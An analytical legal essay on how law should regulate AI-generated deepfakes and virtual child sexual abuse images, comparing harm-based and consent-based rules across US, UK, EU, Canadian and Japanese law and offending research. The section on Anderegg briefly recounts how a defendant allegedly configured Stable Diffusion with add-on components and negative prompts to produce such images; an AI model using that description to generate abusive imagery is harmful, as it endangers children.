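Similarly, if enough fabricated recordings circulate, people may stop believing genuine ones. Each person loses a little, no single clip is responsible, and nobody can sue for that shared loss. Someone depicted in a clip may have a claim, but only for their own injury. The EU directive has the same gap. According to its preamble, online abuse can silence women and drive them out of public life, but the deepfake offence covers only serious harm to the person depicted. The argument that images of nonexistent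 children encourage abuse also concerns victims whom nobody can yet identify.

Delay is another problem, because an English claimant generally has one year from publication to sue for defamation. If a landlord rejects an applicant because of a chatbot's false answer, the applicant may not learn the reason within that year, or ever. *Lachaux* helps a little, because the court counted harm to the claimant's reputation among people who had not yet met him, but he still had to know about the articles to sue.

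Defenders of harm-based rules have several replies. A legislature can act on likely harm without waiting for an injury, as the EU did. It can treat an institution as the victim, as perjury law does. It can also supply accurate information, such as the public register of medals that Breyer proposed. The Cato Institute's *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve* suggests patience. In 1990 *Newsweek* published a warning that electronic photography would let Chinese officials dismiss real photographs of atrocities as fakes, and courts, journalists and forensic tools adapted over the following decades.

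The replies only partly succeed. Past adaptation is weak evidence about the future, because faking a photograph in 1990 took skill and equipment, while making a convincing video now takes a prompt. If a legislature relaxes the proof by declaring every output of a certain kind harmful, courts need only check whether an output is of that kind, and the rule loses most of the protection for fiction and satire that made a harm test attractive. A harm-based rule on outputs probably has little to offer against harms that no single output causes.

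### What a harm test does with the four outputs

A harm-based rule generally leaves the image of the nonexistent child (A) lawful, because no real person appears in it or was harmed in making it. The Supreme Court also relied on the absence of an abused child when it struck down the "appears to be" wording in 2002. A harm-based rule can still punish someone who uses the image to groom a real child. In the Anderegg case, it could cover the alleged sending of images to a minor if the prosecution showed actual, likely or intended harm, but it could not cover possession or production alone.

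The result is least predictable for the labelled nude (B). Abigail George argues that realistic sexual deepfakes are defamatory because they purport to show facts about a person's body and private life, but a clear label weakens that argument. The EU offence requires publication and likely serious harm, and its wording on manipulated images mentions sexual activities, not nudity, so a plain nude may fall outside it. If a rule requires actual distress, two people depicted in identical images could get different results because one coped better. And if the maker never shows the image to anyone, the depicted person may have suffered no harm that a court would recognise, though many people would say the maker wronged them.

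In principle, this design works best for the false claim of a fraud conviction (C). An American court may presume damage from an accusation of crime, subject to constitutional limits, while an English court would require serious harm and consider who read the answer. One reader could be enough if that reader was about to offer the person a job. If the only reader knew the chatbot was unreliable and checked the answer, the lawsuit would probably fail.

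The parody (D) is safe under a rule that requires actual harm through deception, since an audience that gets the joke does not take it as fact. An intent-based rule is riskier, because the satirist may well want the candidate to lose votes. The Texas offence avoids this problem by defining a deepfake video as one made with intent to deceive. If someone reposts the parody as genuine and voters believe it, the candidate can sue for defamation but must prove actual malice, and the voters have no claim.

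## The case for regulating by identity and consent

Under an identity-and-consent trigger, a court asks whom an output depicts and whether that person consented, without requiring proof of harm. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws and policies worldwide on online misinformation and related harms. They found that older rules mostly prohibited false information, while many made since 2023 concern platforms' duties or remedies for victims.

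### Laws with no harm element

In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. Parliament added this offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it took effect in February 2026. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state. The offence does not require an intention to cause alarm, humiliation or distress, as a 2024 government proposal would have. A man who makes a realistic nude of a colleague and never shows it to anyone is therefore guilty, unless he has a reasonable excuse.

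A draft the Danish government published in 2025 would add a likeness right to the country's copyright law. It would prohibit sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, whether or not they are sexual, with an exception for satire and parody. It would not prohibit making an imitation and keeping it private.

Two American bills would create rights to sue. The DEFIANCE bill, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House, would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes claim $150,000 without proving a loss. The NO FAKES bill, introduced in both houses in April 2025, would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both houses when this Congress ends in January 2027. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, already in force, is a hybrid because for deepfakes of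 adults it requires both a lack of consent and either harm or intent to cause harm.

These proposals extend the right of publicity, which lets people sue over unauthorised uses of their name, likeness or voice. Jennifer Rothman, an American law professor, explains in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) that nearly every US state recognises this right, under laws that date back to the early 1900s. But these laws often do not cover a deepfake that someone posts for free. New York's statute for living people covers only advertising and trade. California's common-law claim extends to non-commercial uses, but the plaintiff must prove an injury. Tennessee went further in 2024 and made it unlawful to knowingly publish someone's voice or likeness without authorisation, whether or not the public is deceived.

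### Sobel's argument about forgery

American legislators often describe the images they ban as "digital forgeries", as false, or as indistinguishable from authentic recordings. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that this language misdescribes laws on pornographic deepfakes, because the typical law also covers images that any reasonable viewer could tell from a real recording. Jacob Noti-Victor, reviewing a draft of the article for the online legal journal Jotwell, notes that a disclaimer is generally no defence. California's civil law on intimate deepfakes, for example, doesn't require that an image be likely to deceive, but some laws do. Rothman points out that a Pennsylvania offence covers only fakes that are likely to deceive a reasonable person.

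If deception is not the wrong these laws address, another wrong must be, and Sobel looks for one in existing law. Defamation is a poor fit because a disclaimer can usually defeat the claim. A claim for publicising private facts requires the facts to be true, and a false light claim requires a false impression. Appropriation, the use of someone's identity without permission, is closer, but it generally requires the user to have gained some advantage. Sobel concludes that deepfake laws remedy the same injury as appropriation, but only when the use is highly offensive, a limit that comes from false light.

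He then argues that deepfakes differ in kind from photographs, using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between an index, which points to something that happened, and an icon, which only resembles something. A photograph is an index because light from the scene produced it, while a deepfake is an icon, like a drawing, however much it looks like a photograph. Leaking a real nude photograph reveals what a person's body looks like, but posting a generated one does not, because software invented the body. A reason for banning records of events may therefore not be a reason for banning mere depictions.

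Sobel concludes that these laws ban certain depictions for being outrageous. He thinks legislators are right to do so, since pornographic deepfakes hurt people whether or not anyone believes the images are real. But American courts dislike laws that forbid expression for that reason. Sobel argues that courts have avoided the problem in earlier cases by treating fictional images as if they were factual records. That will be difficult with an image that nobody mistakes for a recording.

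American courts have generally refused to punish people for writing sexual fantasies about real people. In the best-known case, that of the "cannibal cop", a New York police officer wrote online about killing and eating women he knew. A deepfake labelled as fake makes no more of a factual claim than such a story. A court that allows the story but upholds a ban on the deepfake has to explain why realism matters when nobody is deceived.

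One could reply that deception matters more than Sobel allows. According to *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, the harm depends significantly on the chance that people will mistake a deepfake for a photograph. If so, a label should remove much of the harm. This is plausible for a fake news clip, but less so for a nude that a whole school passes around knowing it is fake. A label does not much help the girl in it, who still has to face classmates who have all seen it.

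### Morphed images of real children

American courts have come closest to Sobel's question in cases about morphed images of children, which section 2256(8)(C) of the federal criminal code prohibits. The Supreme Court did not rule on this provision in its 2002 decision on the "appears to be" wording, and said only that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children".

Judge Gregg Costa's opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020) contains the fullest discussion. Mecham had put the faces of his four granddaughters onto pornographic photos and videos of adults. He argued that CSAM loses constitutional protection only because making it involves abusing a child, and nobody had abused a child to make his images. He relied on a 2010 decision about videos of animal cruelty, in which the Supreme Court had called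 CSAM a "special case" because of its link to abuse.

The court rejected the argument. Earlier Supreme Court decisions had also relied on the harm to a child's reputation and feelings, and the judges would not read a brief passage in a case about animals as overruling those decisions. They also pointed out that federal law had long covered lewd pictures of children whom nobody had touched. They held that the First Amendment does not protect a morphed image, because it depicts an identifiable child. The Second and Sixth Circuits had reached the same conclusion in 2011 and 2012.

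The Eighth Circuit had upheld a conviction for a different reason. The defendant had sent his eleven-year-old half-sister an image on Facebook of two adults having sex, with her face in place of the woman's. The court considered the image protected speech because it did not record the abuse of a minor. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the prosecution still survived strict scrutiny because the court saw no less restrictive way to protect the girl from the harm of distribution.

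The two lines of reasoning could lead to different results for someone who never shares a morphed image. If the whole category is unprotected, the government does not have to justify each type of prosecution. Under strict scrutiny, it must justify each one, and a ban on possession is harder to justify when nobody has sent the image to the child or anyone else. Even the Fifth Circuit left open whether someone charged only with private possession could invoke the right to keep obscene material at home. Judge Lee's 2026 decision in *Anderegg* applied that right, but it concerned images of virtual children, so it does not settle the question for images of real children.

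The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal. Gray (2021), in *Do You Know It When You See It?*, found that no federal appeals court had struck down the ban, though most states then had no equivalent.

Sobel counts the law on morphed images among the bans on outrageous depictions that courts have upheld by treating fiction as fact. Mecham's sentence gives some support to this view. The trial judge had applied an increase for sadistic material, which raised the recommended range from 63–78 months to 97–121 months. The Fifth Circuit reversed the increase because the rule requires an image to depict pain being inflicted as the image is made, and the body in Mecham's video was obviously an adult's. The court thus treated the video much like a record of abuse when it upheld the conviction, but as a fabrication when it reviewed the sentence. The two rulings are consistent, however, if the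 conviction is based on the harm the granddaughter suffers when she learns of the video.

Pascale (2023) applies the morphed-image cases to deepfake pornography. Those cases may not apply to images of adults, because the courts relied on the government's special interest in protecting children.

### Can a private deepfake wrong someone?

The English creation offence covers images even if nobody but the maker ever sees them, which is hard to justify if an act is wrong only when it harms someone. In *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick offers a justification, starting with a thought experiment by Carl Öhman. Someone uses public photographs of a woman to make a pornographic deepfake of her, and the technology guarantees that neither she nor anyone else will ever find out, so her reputation, career and peace of mind are safe. Kirkpatrick, like Öhman, expects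 most people to feel that the maker has still wronged her.

To explain why, Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose you owe a man £50 and intend to pay, but he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself the £50. He has received only what you owed him, but he has wronged you, because the payment was yours to authorise. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar authority over performances in their own name. The maker of a deepfake takes over this authority by using someone's face or voice in a performance she never chose to give. On his view, labelling a deepfake does not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not. He does not consider deepfakes wrong in themselves, because the person depicted can consent to them.

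One objection is that this would also condemn portraits, caricatures and daydreams. Kirkpatrick replies that a painter interprets the subject through the painter's own skill, whereas a deepfake model processes the person's biometric data to simulate their presence. Daydreams are exempt because they produce no object outside the mind.

Laws do not consistently follow this distinction. The English offence depends on whether the result looks like a photograph, so a sufficiently realistic painting might qualify. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, found that some American states define the prohibited images by the computer processes used to make them, which is closer to Kirkpatrick's view.

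Critics in the tradition of Mill would say that a wrong without a harm is a poor reason to imprison anyone. Kirkpatrick's own examples give them some support. Breaking a promise is not a crime, and simple trespass in England is usually a civil matter. Forgery is a crime, but under English law the forger must intend someone to accept the document as genuine and act on it to someone's disadvantage. Kirkpatrick also acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" with people who see a private deepfake as an extension of sexual fantasy. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom he quotes, doubt that someone who makes such a deepfake and keeps it private "does anything inherently wrong". Kirkpatrick's argument explains the intuition that private deepfakes are wrong, but it gives people who do not share that intuition little reason to accept a criminal penalty.

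The risk of a leak gives legislatures a better reason to punish private creation. The thought experiment assumes that the file stays secret, but no real phone or cloud account can guarantee that. Once a file exists, its maker can share it in seconds, and a hacker or a former partner can find it. This argument rests on likely harm, so it can persuade people who reject Kirkpatrick's view, but its strength depends on how often private files leak. Kirkpatrick's argument is stronger as a case for civil remedies, such as a right to have the file deleted. It also supports laws that punish people for sharing such images and do not require the victim to prove distress.

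### Which deepfakes the design fits

Rothman sorts deepfakes of people by whether the person agreed and whether the public is deceived. Her four categories are:

- Unauthorised: the person never agreed, as with "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd.
- Authorised: the person agreed, as when Eminem danced with a younger digital version of himself in a music video.
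- Deceptively authorised: someone has legal permission, but the person did not knowingly agree to this use.
- Fictional: the person does not exist, as with the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

An identity-and-consent trigger works best for unauthorised deepfakes. If a politician approves a fake video of himself rescuing a child from a flood, a consent rule does not protect the voters who believe it, because he agreed to the use of his face. Rothman would regulate authorised and fictional deepfakes only when they are likely to deceive the public, which requires a different trigger.

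Deepfakes authorised through deception are the most awkward case, because whether they break a consent rule depends on what the law accepts as consent. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors said that a company had paid them for recordings for "research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers. A federal court allowed their claims under New York's privacy and publicity law to proceed. In an earlier case, however, an appeals court held that a record company could license a singer's old recording for a new song without asking her, because federal copyright law overrode her publicity claim.

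The NO FAKES bill could make this problem worse because it would allow licences of up to ten years and let representatives approve uses without consulting the person. *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, quotes a commentary in which Rothman warned that someone's replica could appear in pornography without that person having any "real awareness" of authorising it. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the person's own agreement to each specific use, though this would be expensive for film studios and record companies.

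### Who counts as identifiable

These laws and proposals differ in how they define an identifiable person. Under the federal ban on morphed images, a person can be recognizable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The NO FAKES bill requires a copy to be "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. A 2024 draft by Representative Darrell Issa was narrower, covering only distinctive characteristics that reasonable people in the relevant market would associate with the person, a test that is easier for famous people to meet than for private individuals.

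Most viewers would not recognize an ordinary person, so a law that protects ordinary people has to count recognition by those who know them. In defamation law, it can already be enough that a claimant's acquaintances understood whom a statement was about.

Blended faces are a harder case. Suppose a user combines photographs of twenty women into one face. If nobody can recognise any of the women, a test based on recognition protects none of them. If one woman's features dominate and her friends recognise her, she has a good argument that the image depicts her. On Kirkpatrick's theory, though, all twenty might have a complaint, because the user took each woman's face as raw material. Courts would find that theory very difficult to apply to a model trained on millions of faces, so recognition is the more workable test.

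American courts have dealt with lookalikes mainly in advertising. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from using a woman who resembled Jacqueline Onassis, and in 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a singer who had imitated her voice. These decisions suggest that a defendant cannot escape liability just by not using the real person's photographs or recordings. But a generator that invents a face may by chance produce one that looks like a stranger in another country, and a law that covered such accidents would punish users for bad luck. The English offence avoids this by applying only to someone who intentionally creates an image of another person.

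### Results for the four outputs

A rule based on identity and consent would not cover the image of the nonexistent child (A), because there is nobody whose consent the maker could have sought. If the maker gave the child a real girl's face, the image would be a morphed image and the rule would apply.

This design handles the labelled nude (B) best. The person depicted does not have to show that anyone was deceived or that she suffered, and under the English offence the maker is guilty before he shares the image. In the United States, the result depends on whether the applicable law requires a likelihood of deception.

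The false claim of a fraud conviction (C) uses a person's name but not their face or voice, so rules on likeness do not cover it. Legislators could not sensibly extend those rules to text, because reporters would then need a criminal's permission to write about the crime.

The creation offence does not cover the parody (D) because the clip is not intimate. A general right over one's voice would cover it, and so would Kirkpatrick's argument, which applies to a cloned voice but not to a hand-drawn caricature. The Danish draft and the NO FAKES bill both make exceptions for parody, so a court would have to decide whether the clip qualifies. Without an exception, the candidate could block it by refusing to consent.

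## Can a state ban images that depict no real person?

The image of the nonexistent child (A) shows nobody who could refuse consent or sue. A state that wants to ban it must therefore justify the ban by what the image looks like or by the danger it poses to real children. Four US Supreme Court decisions between 1969 and 2002 limit both justifications. None of them dealt with an image that is obscene, shows no real child and stays in its owner's home. In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide such a case using the reasoning in those four decisions.

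### The home, the child and the market

Officers searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia prosecuted him for possessing them. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the state claimed a right to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court answered that the state has no business controlling what someone reads or watches in private at home. The ruling protected privacy in the home but left obscenity itself unprotected, and in the 1970s the Court refused to extend the right to people who imported obscene films for private use or carried them across state lines. In a footnote in *Stanley*, the Court also allowed that a state might have compelling reasons to ban possession of some materials.

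In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state may ban sexual images of real children even if they are not obscene under the *Miller* test. A man had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys masturbating, and New York's highest court had thrown out his conviction because the state's law was not limited to obscenity. The Supreme Court reversed, basing its ruling on how the films were made rather than what they showed, since whether a film appeals to the prurient interest has no bearing on whether someone abused a child to make it. The justices reasoned that the film is a permanent record of the abuse, that its circulation adds to the child's injury, and that sales give producers a motive to abuse more children. They thought the value of such films slight at best, and noted that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

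*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) brought the two lines of cases together. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court upheld Ohio's ban on possession because the state was trying to "destroy a market for the exploitative use of children" rather than control his thoughts, and could reasonably expect that punishing buyers would reduce production. The Court added that the photographs preserved the victims' abuse, and that abusers seemed to use such pictures to seduce other children. Only this last reason applies equally well to a picture with no real child in it, and Congress relied on it when it extended the federal ban in 1996.

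### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the extended ban, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" clause. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, found that the images it covered fell into neither unprotected category. They were not necessarily obscene, because prosecutors did not have to meet any part of the *Miller* test, and they were not CSAM in the sense of *Ferber*, because nobody had used a child to make them. In *Ferber*, the Court had even recommended using young-looking adults as a lawful alternative, which the new law made a crime.

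The remaining material was protected speech, and the clause covered a great deal of it. Kennedy pointed out that it would apply to a picture in a psychology manual and to a film about the horrors of sexual abuse. Shakespeare's Juliet is 13, and films such as *American Beauty* and *Traffic* had recently dealt with teenage sexuality. Under the clause, a single explicit scene could be enough for a conviction, whatever the merit of the rest, whereas obscenity law requires a jury to judge the whole work. Few film-makers would risk a sentence of up to 15 years when they could not be sure how a prosecutor would read the law. The Court therefore held the clause overbroad and struck it down entirely, instead of waiting to see which images the government would prosecute.

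The Court also rejected the government's four arguments for the ban. One was that abusers could use the images to groom children. Kennedy replied that abusers can also use cartoons, video games and candy, and that the state can punish an adult who gives a child unsuitable material without banning it for other adults.

On the claim that the images encourage abusers to offend, the Court held that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech. The government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse, which would depend on what a viewer chose to do. But the Court did not rule out a ban supported by evidence of the "significantly stronger, more direct connection" it required.

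Kennedy found the argument about the market implausible. He reasoned that if customers regarded virtual images and real CSAM as interchangeable, producers would switch to computers, because few would risk prison by abusing a child when a fictional image would sell as well. This was speculation in 2002. The next year, a Senate committee concluded that realistic computer-generated material was "prohibitively expensive" and would remain so for the foreseeable future (quoted in Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Now that anyone can generate such images at almost no cost, Kennedy's reasoning implies that they should be displacing photographs of real abuse. That may be happening among people who only want the image. It is less likely among collectors who want a record of real abuse, or among abusers who photograph abuse they would have committed anyway, so his answer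 was probably too optimistic.

The government's last argument was that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a child in an image was real. Kennedy answered that a government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech that resembles it. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but not with this answer. He noted that the government could not name one defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming that his images were computer-generated, but wrote that a narrow ban might be justified if technology ever made cases involving real children impossible to prove. Justice O'Connor would have upheld the ban for computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from real ones, and the two other dissenters agreed. Four of the nine justices were therefore open to an appearance-based ban on at least some images that depict no real person.

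### How the possession charge fell in Anderegg

Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, and the case against Steven Anderegg tests its ban on obscene images of children who do not exist. As Judge Lee recounts, the case began in October 2023, when Meta, the owner of Instagram, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. In the messages, the user explained how he had typed prompts into Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. According to the government, he had installed the model on his own laptop with extra components for depicting genitals, and had used negative prompts, which specify what a model should leave out, to exclude adults.

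Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one of them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, which affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not cover Anderegg's conduct because it involved interstate commerce. His computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. At oral argument, the government had also conceded that its possession case rested solely on his having obscene images in his home. The government then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults. The court found no support for this in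 the decision, because its reasoning depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

The remaining question was whether the government had a compelling reason to override *Stanley*, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government cited grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of proof. In the full opinion, which LAW.co reproduces, the judges compared the government's brief with the one it had filed in *Free Speech Coalition* and found the same arguments with no stronger evidence. Section 1466A covers only obscene images, but that did not strengthen the government's case. The Supreme Court had rejected these reasons because they did not connect the images closely enough to abuse, and the connection is no closer when an image is obscene. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision from 2002 to current technology, but held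 that only the Supreme Court could change it.

The other three counts remain, and the production count alone carries a minimum of five years in prison. Anyone who has an obscene image must have made it or got it from somewhere, and both are still federal crimes. The right that Anderegg established therefore matters mainly when a prosecutor can prove that someone has an image but not how or when he came to have it.

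Local image generation could make the *Stanley* right more important. Stanley had to get his films from someone, so the state could act against the seller or the shipment. A man who generates images on his own laptop needs no supplier. If a later court extended *Stanley* to making an image at home for oneself, obscenity law would apply to him only once he shared an image. The trial judge declined to extend it to that conduct, and the appeal did not raise the question.

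Judge Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance on virtual CSAM "if an appropriate case should arise". The concurrence noted that Justices Thomas and O'Connor had foreseen the problem in 2002, and cited testimony that reports of AI-generated images were adding to investigators' burden. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, likewise argues that the ruling shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that the case will reach the justices. By early December there was no public report of a rehearing or a Supreme Court petition. The ordinary deadline for a petition passed on 23 November, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

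Prosecutions over images that depict no real person are uncommon, which may delay an answer. In 2025 Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* noted that most other federal cases on AI-generated CSAM had involved altered images of actual children. In 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man named Koppenhaver of using an AI website to produce obscene images, but according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man*, the images depicted real female celebrities as minors. Defendants in such cases cannot argue that their images depict no real person.

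### Receiving obscene drawings

Ten months before the *Anderegg* decision, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over images that nobody could mistake for photographs. Officers in Arkansas had found three anime images of sexual acts between young boys and an adult woman on Eddie Seaton's computer. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene depictions of child abuse, and separately of possessing CSAM of real children, which a forensic search had recovered from deleted files. His lawyers reproduce the short opinion in *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026). Seaton argued that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to drawings of fictional children. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional. *Free Speech Coalition* did not help him because the law in that case had not required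 the images to be obscene.

The two decisions are consistent, since Seaton's conviction was for receiving the images and Anderegg's dismissed charge was for keeping them at home. Together with the Supreme Court's decisions, they produce this pattern:

| Image | Keeping it at home | Making it, receiving it or sharing it with adults |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child, obscene or not | Crime (*Osborne*) | Crime (*Ferber*) |
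| Shows no real child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) | Crime (*Seaton*, for receiving) |
| Shows no real child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

As written, two parts of the 2003 law go further than the bottom row allows. They are the "indistinguishable" definition of CSAM and the version of section 1466A that uses only the last part of the *Miller* test. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal judge in Iowa ruled that this version of section 1466A was overbroad. The defendant, a manga collector, later pleaded guilty under the version that requires obscenity.

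The jury instructions in Seaton's trial show how much the middle row leaves to local opinion. The judge told jurors to set aside their own tastes and apply what the adult community in fact accepts, not what it merely tolerates. In their petition to the Supreme Court, Hall and Carpenter argued that a rough cartoon from someone's imagination cannot be obscene when no child was involved. Their argument would bring the reasoning of *Ferber* into obscenity law, which has never required a victim. On 27 March 2026, the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court asked for a response (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*).

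### Real abuse images in training data

Two judges concurring in *Anderegg* raised a point that the government had not. Citing Sobel's article on deepfakes, they noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. An image that depicts no real person might therefore still have real victims, and demand for such images might create demand for real CSAM to train models on. That would revive the reasoning of *Osborne*, but the judges thought the record too thin to decide the matter.

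The best-known evidence is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. The makers of Stable Diffusion had used parts of the list for training. He found 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

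Child-protection groups give this connection a lot of weight. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* stresses that such images do not arise "in a vacuum", because the models learn from existing ones. But the argument has weaknesses as a reason for banning every output. Software that collects billions of links does not pay abusers or order images from them, so it does little to create a market. A model's ability to make such images also probably does not come from a thousand examples among five billion images, because a model that has learned separately what children and naked adults look like can combine the two.

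The argument is much stronger against someone who fine-tunes a model on real CSAM. Such a person needs the real images, may trade to get them, and uses victims' abuse to make more pornography. But a ban on this basis would be triggered by the model's training data rather than the image's appearance. Prosecutors would have to prove what the model was trained on, and identical images from a model trained without CSAM would remain lawful.

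### Do the images lead to abuse?

The Supreme Court's invitation to show a stronger connection makes research on offending important. The judges in *Anderegg* looked at some of it and called the results inconclusive. In a footnote, they cited a 2021 US Sentencing Commission study, which found that 43.9% of people sentenced federally for possessing CSAM had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. In 2012, however, the commission had reported that most research does not suggest that viewing CSAM causes people with no other risk factors to commit sexual offences.

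The share of CSAM possessors found to have also abused children depends heavily on whether researchers use official records or self-reports. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined earlier studies of men caught for online offences, mostly involving CSAM. About 12% had a previous contact offence in official records, while 55% admitted one in the six samples that used self-reports. In nine follow-up samples totalling 2,630 men, about 2% were recorded as committing a new contact offence over follow-up periods of 1.5 to 6 years. This figure is probably an underestimate because it also comes from records, but it does not suggest that most viewers abuse a child soon after their release.

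Even the 55% figure does not show whether the images caused any abuse. Attraction to children may lead a man both to collect the images and to abuse. Kingston and colleagues (2008), in *Pornography Use and Sexual Aggression*, came closer to isolating the effect of pornography by following 341 men who had already offended against children and accounting for their assessed risk. Frequent use of pornography predicted reoffending mainly among the higher-risk men, but use of deviant pornography, which includes material with children or violence, predicted it at every level of risk. This is some evidence for the government's view, though men who seek out deviant material may differ from the others in ways that a risk score misses.

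Some evidence also supports the opposite theory, that images can substitute for abuse. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) examines crime statistics from a country where pornography became widely available after communist rule ended in 1989, and where possessing CSAM was legal until 2007. Reported sexual abuse of children fell during this period. But much else in the country changed at the same time, including the police and perhaps people's willingness to report abuse. National totals also cannot show whether the people who used the material offended less.

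These studies mainly concern photographs and films of real people, and most of the data on individuals come from men the police had caught. None of them compares people who use wholly generated images with similar people who do not. A randomised experiment would be unethical and, in most countries, illegal. The research therefore gives a legislature no good way to estimate whether access to the image of the nonexistent child (A) would raise or lower the number of children abused. Access could also make some people more likely to abuse children and others less likely. An American government that must prove a direct connection will lose on this evidence, as would anyone who had to prove that the images are harmless.

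### Canada's reasoned apprehension of harm

Canadian courts have let the legislature act on similarly mixed evidence. The Canadian Criminal Code defines obscenity as the "undue exploitation of sex", which judges long applied according to community standards of decency. In *R v Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that moral disapproval was no longer a sufficient reason to restrict expression, and based the test on the risk of harm instead. Depictions of explicit sex with violence are almost always obscene. Depictions of explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanising are obscene if they create a substantial risk of harm, meaning they predispose people to act antisocially, for example by mistreating women. Depictions of other explicit sex between adults are generally lawful. The judges accepted that a direct link between such images and harm might be impossible to prove, but thought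 it reasonable for Parliament to presume that the images affect attitudes.

*Butler* is often described as replacing morality with harm, which is accurate about the law's purpose, but its trigger is closer to appearance. The judge or jury infers the risk of harm from the film's content, and the prosecutor does not have to identify anyone the film injured or any viewer it changed.

The same court dealt with imaginary children in *R v Sharpe* (2001). John Robin Sharpe was charged over photographs of boys and stories he had written, and British Columbia's courts had struck down the ban on possession. Chief Justice McLachlin restored it. She held that "person" under 18 in the law includes imaginary people, so drawings can qualify. Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof that the material leads to abuse. The court found that this standard was met, although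 it acknowledged evidence that some people use such material to relieve urges they might otherwise act on.

The court then read two exceptions into the law. One covers material that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use, such as a diary or a private drawing. The other covers recordings of lawful sexual activity that the participants keep to themselves, so that a teenage couple do not commit a crime by filming each other. At his retrial in 2002, Sharpe was convicted over the photographs and acquitted over the stories, which the judge found to have artistic merit.

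Canada's exception for self-made material would treat Anderegg's situation in almost the opposite way from American law. The exception covers both making and keeping, so a man who draws an obscene picture of an invented child and shows nobody commits no offence. In the United States, he could keep the picture but face prosecution for drawing it. A Canadian who downloads someone else's drawing has no right to keep it at home. It is less clear whether someone who prompts an image generator has created the result "alone", because the model's developers and the people in its training data contributed to it. A court might ignore those contributions if it is concerned with freedom of thought, but would have good reason to count them if it is concerned with how easily a realistic file can leak.

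### Japan's requirement of a real child

Japan's 1999 child-pornography law protects real people under 18, and prosecutors must show that an image depicts one. When the Diet made possession a crime in 2014, it left out manga, anime and computer graphics of invented children. Publishers and artists had campaigned against including them, and lawmakers dropped a proposal for research into whether such works lead to crime.

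In Japan, an image that depicts no real person is still subject to the general obscenity provision, article 175 of the Penal Code, which prohibits distributing obscene material but not keeping it for oneself. Publishers usually avoid prosecution by obscuring the genitals. A photorealistic image of a nonexistent child (A) could therefore be lawful to make and keep in Japan, and perhaps lawful to sell if a small digital mosaic covered the genitals. In England, a person could be imprisoned for making the same image, even if they never showed it to anyone.

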